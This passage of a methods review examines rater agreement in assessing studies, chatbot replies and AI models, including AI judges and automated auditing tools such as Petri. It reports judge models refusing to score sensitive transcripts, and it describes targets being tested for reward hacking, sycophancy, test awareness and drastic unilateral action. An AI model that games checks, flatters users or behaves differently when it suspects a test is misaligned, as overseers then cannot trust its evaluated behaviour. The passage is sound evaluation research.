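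*Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* tested how well raters agreed when using PROBAST, a tool for judging whether flaws in a study could distort the apparent accuracy of a prediction model. Six raters assessed 20 studies with only the published guidance, then 22 others after tailored training.

Research teams also report agreement when they use these tools in literature reviews. Recent examples are *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas* (on brain tumours), *Quality appraisal of radiomics-based studies on chondrosarcoma* (on a bone cancer) and *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment* (which used PROBAST). The agreement they report is mostly much better.

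| Tool | Setting | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METRICS | Reliability test, no training | 3 | ICC 0.39 |
| METRICS | Reliability test, one hour of training | 3 | ICC 0.43 |
| RQS | Reliability test, no training | 3 | ICC 0.55 |
| RQS | Reliability test, brief training | 3 | ICC 0.30 |
| PROBAST | Reliability test, published guidance only | 6 | AC1 0.07–0.54, depending on the part of the tool |
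| PROBAST | Reliability test, after tailored training | 6 | AC1 0.29–0.78, depending on the part of the tool |
| METRICS | Review of brain tumour studies | 3 | ICC 0.63 |
| RQS | Review of brain tumour studies | 3 | ICC 0.71 |
| METRICS | Review of bone cancer studies | 3 | ICC 0.96 |
| RQS | Review of bone cancer studies | 3 | ICC 0.98 |
| PROBAST | Review of studies on cognitive impairment | 2 | Kappa 0.78 |

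One reason for the difference is that the papers in the bone cancer review varied more in quality. Their METRICS scores ran from 37% to 95%, while those in the reliability test had a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points, so the reviewers' task was easier. Members of a review team have also chosen to work together on a narrow subject, and may share habits that strangers don't.

Selective reporting could be another reason. Of 44 earlier reviews that used the RQS, 27 gave only a consensus score, ten didn't explain how they arrived at their scores, and only seven measured agreement. Teams that found they disagreed may have preferred to resolve their differences and publish the consensus score. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues warn that a consensus may simply be the opinion of the most experienced rater.

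Two auditing firms with separate staff are probably more like the recruited radiologists than like a review team, so the lower figures are the safer guide to how closely the firms would agree. Experience may improve agreement. The highest ICC in the METRICS test, 0.87, was between the most experienced rater in each group, though this result comes from a single pair.

Raters in the METRICS test agreed even less on the papers' overall quality categories than on their scores. Kappa for the categories was −0.01 among the untrained raters and 0.16 among the trained ones, although both groups gave the papers an average score of 63%.

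The RQS test also suggests that researchers may score their own work too generously, though only two of the 33 papers included a self-assigned score. Those scores were 27 and 23 out of a possible 36, while the six independent raters gave the same papers an average of 14.8 and 12.8.

### Mistakes, interpretations and principles

Two assessors may disagree because one of them overlooked a sentence, because they read an unclear criterion differently, or because they understand the criterion and each other but have different ideas of what good work looks like. Rereading the evidence corrects an oversight, and a clearer rubric can settle a difference of interpretation, but neither will settle a disagreement about what good work is.

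Asking people to score the same material twice helps to show why raters disagree, since someone who makes careless mistakes should disagree with themselves as well as with others. In the METRICS study, six further radiologists scored 17 papers twice, 60 days apart. The ICC between each radiologist's two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. Carelessness therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between radiologists, who seem to have applied the checklist in stable but different ways.

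In radiomics, many of the disagreements between raters seem to come from interpreting items differently. For example, one item in the Radiomics Quality Score (RQS) gives credit for "imaging at multiple time points", which raters could reasonably take to mean several scans in one session or scans taken months apart. One group of raters had a kappa of −0.1 on this item, slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

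Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed about principles. In interviews after the scoring, Expert A described looking first for anything that could hurt the user. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. The average scores they gave were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

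The clearest example is the boundaries factor. Expert C gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. On average, A scored boundaries 1.7 points higher than C did.

Alpha for this factor was −0.20. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, so this value does not establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. For example, if one person gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would differ on every reply, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither person had ranked any reply above another.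 The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly.

The evidence that the raters disagreed on principle is convincing for boundaries and weaker elsewhere. No rater scored the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that of the person. The raters may also have made their scores sound more principled than they were when they explained them afterwards.

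A further doubt is whether Jafari and colleagues interpreted their two harm scales correctly. Their method defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but their results treat high harm scores as a sign of greater harm. They therefore conclude that Expert C, who averaged more than 4.7 on both harm scales, was consistently pessimistic and the most worried of the three experts. If 5 meant the least harm, C was the least worried. That seems more likely, because Expert A also averaged at least 4 on both scales and thought that most replies were acceptable.

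Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because it would force one expert to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and long calibration sessions could produce conformity instead of independent judgement. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists consider good care, but an auditor has the narrower job of applying a stated criterion, whether or not they agree with it.

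The boundaries criterion could be split into two questions: does the reply state that it comes from an AI, and does it suggest professional help? Experts A and C would probably give the same answers to both. They would still disagree about whether suggesting professional help is enough, but a regulator or whoever commissions the audit could decide that before the scoring begins. People could still contest the decision, but readers could see who had made it.

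The legal experts' disagreement is harder to classify. Two of the six leaned strongly in opposite directions, one scoring about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have risen from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues were right to keep their scores, since removing the people who disagree nearly always improves agreement. When the study took place, no court had interpreted the relevant parts of the Act and the technical standards were unfinished, so nobody could say whether the strict expert or the lenient one was right.

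Reuel and colleagues found less evidence that some raters were stricter than others. In five of their seven categories, scores varied much more with the item than with the rater. This suggests that a few difficult reports caused much of the disagreement.

### Why more raters may not help

If the psychiatrists' errors were independent, a larger panel would fix the low reliability. With a single-rater ICC of 0.269, the averaging formula given earlier shows that about 11 psychiatrists would be needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80. Ratings of boundaries alone, with an ICC of 0.087, would need 42.

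Averaging reduces independent errors, but not the effect of an outlook that all the raters share. Suppose half of the variance that doesn't come from the replies comes from such an outlook, perhaps because the psychiatrists all trained in the same tradition. The average of 11 psychiatrists' ratings would then have a reliability of only about 0.40, and adding more psychiatrists with the same outlook could not raise it above 0.42.

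Eleven psychiatrists who thought like Expert A would give an average score of about 3.8 for boundaries, and 11 who thought like Expert C would give about 2.1. Either panel could mislead, because it would look reliable when examined on its own and a second panel of the same kind would confirm its result. A mixed panel's average would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of each the organisers recruited, and might match nobody's opinion of the replies.

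### The halo effect

Assessors can also let a general impression influence every score they give, which psychologists call the halo effect. A confident presentation might lead someone to score a product highly for security, memory and ease of use without much evidence about any of them.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, looked for this effect in a comparison run by a global bank's innovation laboratory. Ten suppliers demonstrated platforms for building AI agents, and panels of technical and business staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as planning, memory and explainability. The laboratory kept only the average scores, so nobody can calculate how closely the panel members agreed. Ali and colleagues could only estimate the size of the panels, at about three to ten members each,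 from the decimals in the averages (7.44, for instance, is 67 divided by 9).

The averages were enough for Ali and colleagues to test for a halo effect with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on different dimensions rise and fall together. It approaches 1 when a platform that does well on one dimension does well on all of them. Krippendorff's alpha, despite the similar name, measures agreement between raters.

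The result was 0.98. Eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score, and the ninth, ease of use, had a correlation of 0.66. A platform's memory and its support for common technical standards are engineered separately, so Ali and colleagues thought it unlikely that the two would match so closely in such different products. They concluded that the panels had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine" and that the scores reflected presentation as much as capability.

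Good companies could produce the same pattern by being good at most things. Five platforms also scored between 61.7 and 69.2 out of 90 and the other five between 32.0 and 43.0, a gap large enough to make almost any two dimensions correlate. Cronbach's alpha, recalculated from the published averages, is only about 0.68 among the top five platforms and 0.82 among the bottom five. These are rough figures from very few platforms, but they suggest that the panels noticed differences within each group. Letta, for example, had the highest memory score of all ten platforms but the lowest score in the top group for reflection, the ability to detect and correct its own errors.

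So a halo effect may well explain the gap between the groups, but the test can't rule out a real difference in quality. Having separate people score each dimension from logs and test results would give a clearer answer than any further analysis of these averages.

A halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every score, can make assessors agree more. If everyone on a panel watches the same impressive demonstration, they may all give high scores on all nine dimensions. Each dimension would then appear reliable, even though the scores reflected a single shared impression. The psychiatrists' scores had a milder version of this problem. Their scores for the potential severity of a harm and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, so the second score added little to the first.

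### Is it documented, or is it adequate?

People might agree more on whether something is documented than on whether it is good enough. The three alphas at the start of this section fit that idea, with agreement highest on how much detail a report contained, lower on whether a system complied with the law, and lowest on the quality of a reply. But those studies also differed in their raters, scales and range of material, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence.

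In the brain tumour review, three readers rated the same papers using METRICS. The tool includes five preliminary questions, called conditions, which establish what kind of methods a paper used and therefore which items apply. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.79 on the conditions and 0.44 on the items, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. Since the readers and papers were the same for both, neither can explain the difference.

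The dedicated METRICS test also suggests, though less clearly, that raters agree more on matters of record than on matters of judgement. Raters agreed well on only five of the 30 items. Two of these cover whether the researchers followed a recognised reporting guideline and whether the data came from more than one centre, according to the checklist summary in *Multiparametric MRI and artificial intelligence in predicting and monitoring treatment response*. As expected, raters agreed less on whether the patients were representative and whether the diagnosis used for comparison was of high quality. But they also agreed less on whether the paper gave the scanner settings and the time between the scan and the diagnosis, which look like matters of record.

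The older RQS contains stronger counterexamples. One item gives credit for documenting the imaging protocol, and its kappa was 0.03 in one group and 0.32 in the other. Another covers whether the researchers had shared their code and data, and its kappas were −0.21 and 0.03. The raters found it unclear what counted as a public protocol, and the several levels of credit for openness confused them. But they agreed fairly well (0.75 and 0.56) on whether a paper reported calibration statistics, which compare predicted risks with actual outcomes. The two items that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues single out as the most reproducible were about practices that almost no paper had attempted, so agreeing on them took little skill.

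The AI Act excerpts only partly fit the pattern. The legal experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data governance, and Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They disagreed less about Article 12, on keeping records, and about human oversight, although oversight seems to require as much judgement as Articles 10 and 15.

Overall, the evidence suggests that people agree well when a question has a few clearly defined answers and the relevant fact is on the page. They may disagree about whether documentation has enough detail, because "enough" is a judgement about quality. They can also disagree about whether something exists when the evidence is ambiguous, as Huang and colleagues' two assessors did over whether one project had a query limit. Clear examples may help with the vaguer questions, since Reuel and colleagues' volunteers agreed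 well on a scale whose top score required "sufficient detail".

Those volunteers, however, scored only whether reports described their evaluations, not whether the evaluations were sound. An auditor can assess both separately. PROBAST+AI, an updated version of PROBAST that covers AI models, makes a similar distinction. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* explains that assessors answer 34 questions about how researchers developed and tested a model, with "no information" as a separate answer from "no" and "probably no". Assessors can therefore record that a paper leaves something out without guessing whether the researchers did it badly.

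## Studies of AI models used as assessors

An AI model can serve as a judge or as an automated auditor. A judge model reads evidence that someone else has collected and scores it against a rubric, much as the psychiatrists and legal experts did. An automated auditor also produces the evidence, by designing and running the test conversations. If several judge models score the same transcripts, a researcher can learn how consistently they score, but not whether another auditor would have produced similar transcripts.

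### Petri's three roles

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three AI models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. It then holds a conversation with the target, the model under test, and simulates the target's whole environment, including the user, the setting and the results of any software tools the target tries to use. The judge reads the transcript and scores it.

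Petri comes with more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. The dimensions include sycophancy (flattering the user or giving in to them) and whether the target seemed to know it was being tested. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that justify the score.

In Petri's original design, as Anthropic described it, the judge's scores helped pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. The scores have since become more important. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

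Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions on each target with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript, giving 1,086 judgements per target. Using several auditors and judges stops any one model from determining the result, but it doesn't make the absolute scores meaningful. A deception score depends on how many of the seed instructions give the target a reason to deceive, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models and not to interpret a score on its own.

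### How closely judge models match people

Several studies from 2026 checked judge models against people on compliance or safety tasks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) rated 18 AI models on four kinds of risk named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, such as helping with cyberattacks. Two judge models scored the replies, and two people independently scored a random sample. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether chatbot replies broke particular rules in a rubric.

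*EADC* (2026) compared a judge model with a legal expert on answers to compliance questions. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) had a human reviewer check a judge model's verdicts on answers about the EU AI Act.

| Study | Judge model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Emmerson and colleagues | Kappa 0.78–0.82 | Similar |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa 0.71, from 180 comparisons | Kappa 0.76, from 90 comparisons |
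| *EADC* | Correlation 0.82, from 36 answers | One expert only |
| *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* | Same verdict in 50 of 50 cases | One reviewer only |

In the two studies with a human comparison, the judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. These levels of agreement are also higher than the alpha of 0.651 among the legal experts who scored documentation for compliance with the AI Act. But the tasks were narrower. Deciding whether a single reply breaks a stated rule is easier than deciding whether a company manages risk adequately, and none of the four studies asked a judge model to assess a company's risk management.

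In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, the AI judge agreed with the human reviewer in all 50 cases, but this was partly luck. The judge had scored every answer three times, and its verdicts varied in two of the cases. The researchers compared only one of the three verdicts with the human reviewer's. If they had used a "fail" in both inconsistent cases, agreement would have been 48 out of 50, which would still be good. But someone who runs such a judge only once can't tell which of its verdicts would change on a second run.

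Small judge models can be much less stable. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested four of them on 49 annotated exchanges, using criteria from the AI Act, European data protection law and other rules. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The order doesn't affect whether a reply complies with the law, so an auditor can reorder the questions as a simple test before trusting a judge.

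Overall agreement can also hide the most serious mistakes. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that need to compare AI models on their own computers, such as a Norwegian public agency with confidential data. They compared several smaller judge models with GPT-5, a larger one, and counted how often a smaller judge gave a "low" or "pass" to a conversation that GPT-5 had rated as a critical or high-severity failure. The smallest judge did this in 44% of such cases and the two largest in about 10%. When GPT-5 rated the same conversations again, it did this in 4%.

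A judge that misses nearly half of the severe failures is unsuitable for an audit, even if it ranks the models in the right order. However, this measure uses GPT-5's verdicts as the reference, and GPT-5 can miss failures too. If GPT-5 and a smaller judge both overlooked a kind of failure, the measure would not count it against the smaller judge.

Judge models sometimes refuse to score transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two judges rated the behaviour of a Petri auditor in 893 transcripts. One judge, Claude Opus 5, declined to rate 126 of them, which were mostly about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other declined nine. When only one judge scored a transcript, the researchers used that score alone, so many of the most sensitive transcripts have a rating from only one judge.

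One of the judges that Emmerson and colleagues used also refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. An agreement statistic covers only the items that both assessors scored, so if a judge refuses the most dangerous material, its kappa measures agreement only on the rest.

### Nine judges, about two votes

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to take the majority verdict of several judges, which works well if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine AI models from seven developers make different mistakes.

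The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. On a set of 1,000 pairs, the individual models were right about 65% to 72% of the time. Nine judges with the same error patterns as the models, but making their errors independently, would have reached about 94% by majority vote, while the actual panel reached 72%.

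The reason is that the models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. If *k* judges have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between judges, so the nine judges provided as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8.

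All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong about 29 of them. Unanimous wrong answers would have been extremely rare if judges this accurate had made their errors independently.

*Who judges the judges?* proposes sending a case to a person whenever the judges disagree. This is sensible, but mistakes that all the judges agree on would go unreviewed. An auditor would also need to check a random sample of the cases where all the judges agree.

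Kohli's results don't transfer directly to audits. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no more independent of one another.

Kohli emphasises that the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one set of sentences and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. An auditor who cannot identify the best judge might still prefer a panel.

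*SynthAVE* (2026) found similar dependence among judges in a very different task, checking labels for products in online shops. Its 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes by the same formula. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families. In this study, the panel did beat every individual judge, and adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt.

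High agreement between judge models is hard to interpret. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models follow the norms of research integrity, two judge models had a kappa of 0.94 across more than 20,000 replies. Three people who scored 1,000 of the replies had kappas between 0.85 and 0.89. The models may have applied the rubric more carefully than the people did, or they may have shared habits of interpretation that the people didn't. The models' agreement with each other doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also compared each model with the people's majority verdict, which can partly distinguish the two. Agreement among the people, and between the people and the models, was lowest on requests whose improper purpose was hidden.

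### Three programs with one set of rules

Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, reports even higher agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.93 to 1.00 for three coders. The study looked for gaps in UNICEF's guidance on AI and children by scoring 353 sentences from it on five criteria: how much evidence the sentence gave, whether it explained how a risk leads to harm, how clearly it assigned responsibility, whether it set a measurable target, and how easily an organisation could put it into practice.

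Few human assessors agree this closely, but the coders in Meng's agreement test were three rule-based programs, one with strict thresholds, one with moderate and one with loose. Meng's method allows for a varied panel that includes machine-learning classifiers and large language models, but this test included neither.

Suppose three programs score a sentence by counting words from the same list, such as "audit" and "monitor". The strict program requires three of these words to give credit, the moderate one requires two, and the loose one requires one. They can disagree only about sentences with one or two of the words. If the list leaves out "inspect", all three will miss the same sentences, and their agreement will be as high as before.

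Meng's alpha of 1.00 for explaining how risks lead to harm means that the three programs agreed on the score for each of the 353 sentences, so the choice of threshold made no difference. This matters because a result that changed with every small adjustment would be useless. But the comparison tests only the programs' settings, and it provides almost no evidence that a person, or a program built on different rules, would find the same gaps.

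Meng also compared the scores with outside evidence, which is a more demanding test. Meng measured how often the US government's AI risk management framework, the EU AI Act and a Europol report on cybercrime each discussed matters such as auditing and accountability under each of UNICEF's ten requirements. The correlation was 0.21 with the ease-of-implementation score and 0.40 with the overall gap score. With only ten requirements, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative. The scores therefore have much less support than the alphas alone would suggest. Meng calls these correlations relatively weak and treats them as exploratory.

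### The same agents, judged again

Naik and colleagues' scheme, which awards AI agents up to seven stripes, provides a more informative test because the researchers repeated their assessments both with the same evidence and with different evidence. Each panel of three AI judges read a selection of the agent's files.

| What changed | Agents | Same level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New panel, same files | 30 | 27 | 0.79 |
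| New panel, same files (a separate repeat) | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| New panel and, for most agents, different files | 22 | 11 | 0.09 |

A new panel nearly always reached the same level when given the same files, but the levels matched for only half of the 22 agents when the selection of files changed as well. Most agents get either zero stripes or one, so chance would have produced about ten matches. Kappa was 0.09 (interval −0.24 to 0.42), so the true agreement may be somewhat better than chance, but it is clearly worse than with fixed files.

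In the comparison of 22 agents, the panel of judges and the files changed together, so that comparison alone can't show which one mattered. But when the files stayed the same, a new panel rarely changed the level, so the files are the more likely cause.

A smaller experiment better separates the effect of file selection from disagreement between panels. For nine agents, the researchers made a new selection that gave priority to files whose names suggested safety checks. With this selection, 23 of 54 safety ratings changed, but none of the agents' headline levels did. When two panels read the same files, only six of 54 safety ratings differed.

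Alpha alone would have hidden the problem. Even when the files changed, alpha for the individual ratings was 0.81, high enough for firm conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. But alpha leaves out missing scores, which were the main difference between the panels. If one panel rated a safety feature and the other couldn't find it, alpha excluded that feature, but the gate rules did not. Kappa for whether a gate capability could be rated at all was 0.81 in the 30-agent comparison and only 0.29 when the files changed.

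The gate capabilities that the judges failed to assess all depended on material missing from their selection. For one agent, the judges could see time limits on individual commands but not the main loop, where any limit on the whole run would be, so they were right not to guess. A second panel with the same selection would probably also have abstained, and the panels' agreement would have seemed to support the procedure.

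The good results with fixed files are also limited because all the judges came from one family of models, and a single version, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote 87 of the first panel's 90 answers. The three judges on a panel were mostly the same model run three times, so their agreement is closer to repeat reliability than to inter-rater reliability. If their errors were correlated as strongly as those of same-family judges in *SynthAVE*, three judges would be worth about one and a half independent votes.

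No human rated any of the agents, and the people who ran the study had also designed the method. The judges had to support their ratings with quotations, and a program confirmed that 99% of the quotations appeared in the cited files. But nobody has yet checked whether the quotations justified the ratings. Judges in the first panel agreed poorly on two of the safety capabilities, with an alpha of 0.22 for reporting errors openly and 0.37 for keeping untrusted text apart from instructions.

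### How much of the score comes from the auditor

In all these comparisons, the evidence already existed and only its selection could vary. An automated auditor writes new test conversations each time, so its choices can affect the evidence much more.

Gautam and colleagues used eight scenarios in Norwegian and ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge ten times each. Half the targets were ordinary models with safety training, and the other half were the same models with their tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. SimpleAudit scored each run from 0 to 100.

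The identity of the target accounted for 0.52 of the variation in scores, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25. These are partial shares, each calculated after setting aside the variation due to the other two, so they can add up to more than 1. The results were similar for the safety-trained models alone. The target mattered most, as it should in a useful test, but the choice of auditor and judge also affected the scores.

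Differences between judges matter less when the goal is only to compare two models, because a consistently strict judge lowers both scores. Gautam and colleagues found that reliable judges disagreed mostly because some were consistently stricter than others, although they didn't measure exactly how much of the disagreement would cancel out in a comparison.

The choice of auditor affected how far apart the models scored. When GPT-5 was the auditor, all the safety-trained models scored so low that the gaps between them largely disappeared. A very capable auditor may therefore be the best choice for finding failures but a poor one for ranking models.

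Scores also varied between identical runs. For safety-trained models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. Gautam and colleagues report that this gap shrank to 0.9 points with nine runs, and conclude that ten runs are enough to detect differences of at least 5 points. But the ten-run average included those nine runs, so the gap had to be small. If single runs vary this much, the average of ten fresh runs would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run average, and the error in the difference between two models would be about 4 points. Ten runs should be enough to detect a difference of 20 points, but would not reliably detect one of 5.

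The wording of the scenarios also affects scores. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, fewer targets mentioned that they might be taking a test, but several also got lower, and therefore better, scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative, even though the models hadn't changed. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for such action had become less obvious and some targets missed them.

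Emmerson and colleagues used AI models to rewrite existing test questions and build scenarios around them. A person compared a sample with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Scores for replies to the other 17% would not measure the original harm, even if the judges agreed perfectly.

### What the auditor had read beforehand

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much Petri's results depend on the background material the auditor receives. The idea came from Anthropic researchers, who had given the auditor real system prompts and other resources to make its scenarios more realistic. Slater and colleagues paired each of two auditors with each of two targets and ran 20 audits per pair in each condition. In one condition the auditor received nothing extra. In another it could consult an existing codebase, and in a third it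 could read transcripts of the target taking a published benchmark on a similar behaviour.

Three judge models from other developers scored three behaviours, and the researchers averaged their scores. The judges agreed moderately, with an alpha of 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking (here, making a software project's checks report success without doing the work) and 0.75 for sycophancy. Only the alpha for harmful requests is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

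The background material affected the reward hacking scores far more than this moderate disagreement might suggest. Across the four pairs, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52), and the benchmark transcripts multiplied them by 24.7 (95% interval 12.4 to 49.2). If half of the audits would score above a certain level without extra material, about 22% would do so with the codebase and about 96% with the transcripts.

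The table gives the average reward hacking scores, from 1 to 10, where higher means more of the behaviour.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

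Grok 4.5's average score could therefore range from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on which model tested it and what that model had read. Someone who saw only one of these scores would conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats (1.3) or that it nearly always does (9.1). Both scores could be accurate for their transcripts, so better judges would not bring them closer together.

The codebase clearly lowered the score only when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, scores were already close to the minimum, so they had little room to fall. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's creativity, or that targets may behave better when a scenario seems more real. The low score would be misleading if the first explanation is right, but closer to everyday behaviour if the second is. The study can't show which explanation is right.

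Along with the transcripts, the auditor had received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, which described the behaviour in general terms. When the researchers supplied only the abstract in a follow-up experiment, most of the increase in scores remained. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation that scores rose because the auditor learned the target's habits from the transcripts. The transcripts did seem to add a little, especially in audits of Grok.

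The researchers then tried a second set of reward hacking scenarios, which other researchers had written. The transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a codebase, this time from a larger library, still lowered them for three of the four pairs. When the judges used the scenarios' original yes-or-no rubric instead of the 1-to-10 scale, neither effect was statistically significant, perhaps because a yes-or-no answer is less sensitive to small changes.

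The researchers found no consistent effect for the other two behaviours, but the codebase may still have made a difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. DeepSeek seemed considerably more sycophantic than Grok without the codebase and slightly less sycophantic with it. These are comparisons of 20 audits each, and the researchers present the results for individual pairs only as descriptions, so the reversal may not replicate. Still, it is a reason to doubt that comparing models always removes the auditor's influence.

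Refusals affected this study too, and Slater and colleagues replaced their planned judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. In the tests of harmful compliance, the provider's safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as an auditor unless it had the codebase, so the researchers had to leave that auditor out of the analysis. They used no human judges, and every audit involved a coding agent, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in other settings.

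## Exercises in which several teams tested the same model

Like automated auditors, teams of people make many choices when they build a test, and these choices can affect the result. Several teams can measure this effect by testing the same model separately, much as chemists send samples of the same water to several laboratories to compare their lead measurements.

### Variation within a team and between teams

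If one team scores a model at 70 and another at 75, the gap means little if each team's own score moves by 5 points whenever it repeats the test. A comparison between laboratories therefore treats each result as a sum of three parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is team *i*'result on run *j*, $\mu$ is the average over all teams, $b_i$ is how far team *i*'s results typically lie from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation from one run to the next. If $b_i$ has variance $\sigma_L^2$ and $e_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma_r^2$, a single result from a team picked at random has variance $\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$.

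If the standard deviation is 3 points between runs by the same team and 4 points between teams, a single result has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging ten runs by one team reduces this only to about 4.1, because repeating the test doesn't remove the effect of how that team works. To estimate both sources of variation, each team has to run the test more than once, and the teams must not compare results until they have all finished.

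### Three institutes and one set of sums

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes an exercise from October and November 2024. Government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

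Singapore still got 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and output logs and traced the differences in the model's arithmetic scores to the test software's limit on answer length and its method of extracting the final answer from the text. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the British score was 94.8%.

The institutes had debugged their code together before they produced the final scores, so those scores are poor evidence of how closely separate teams would agree. The first scores are better evidence, and a company that had hired only one team would have received that team's first score with no sign of a problem.

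The published margins of error (0.5 points for the American team and 0.6 for the British) don't help much either. They are about the size expected from randomly sampling 1,319 questions, the number in GSM8K, so they seem to describe how much the score might change with different questions. But the teams all used the same questions, and the institutes published no repeat runs to show how much each team's score varies on them.

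On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. All three scores are valid. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, but an auditor of dangerous abilities needs to know what the model can do when someone tries hard, and the American score is a better guide to that.

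### Many participants but one test

The next two exercises were much larger, but they reveal less about differences between teams. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which took place in early 2025. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and the participants judged the replies in the languages they knew.

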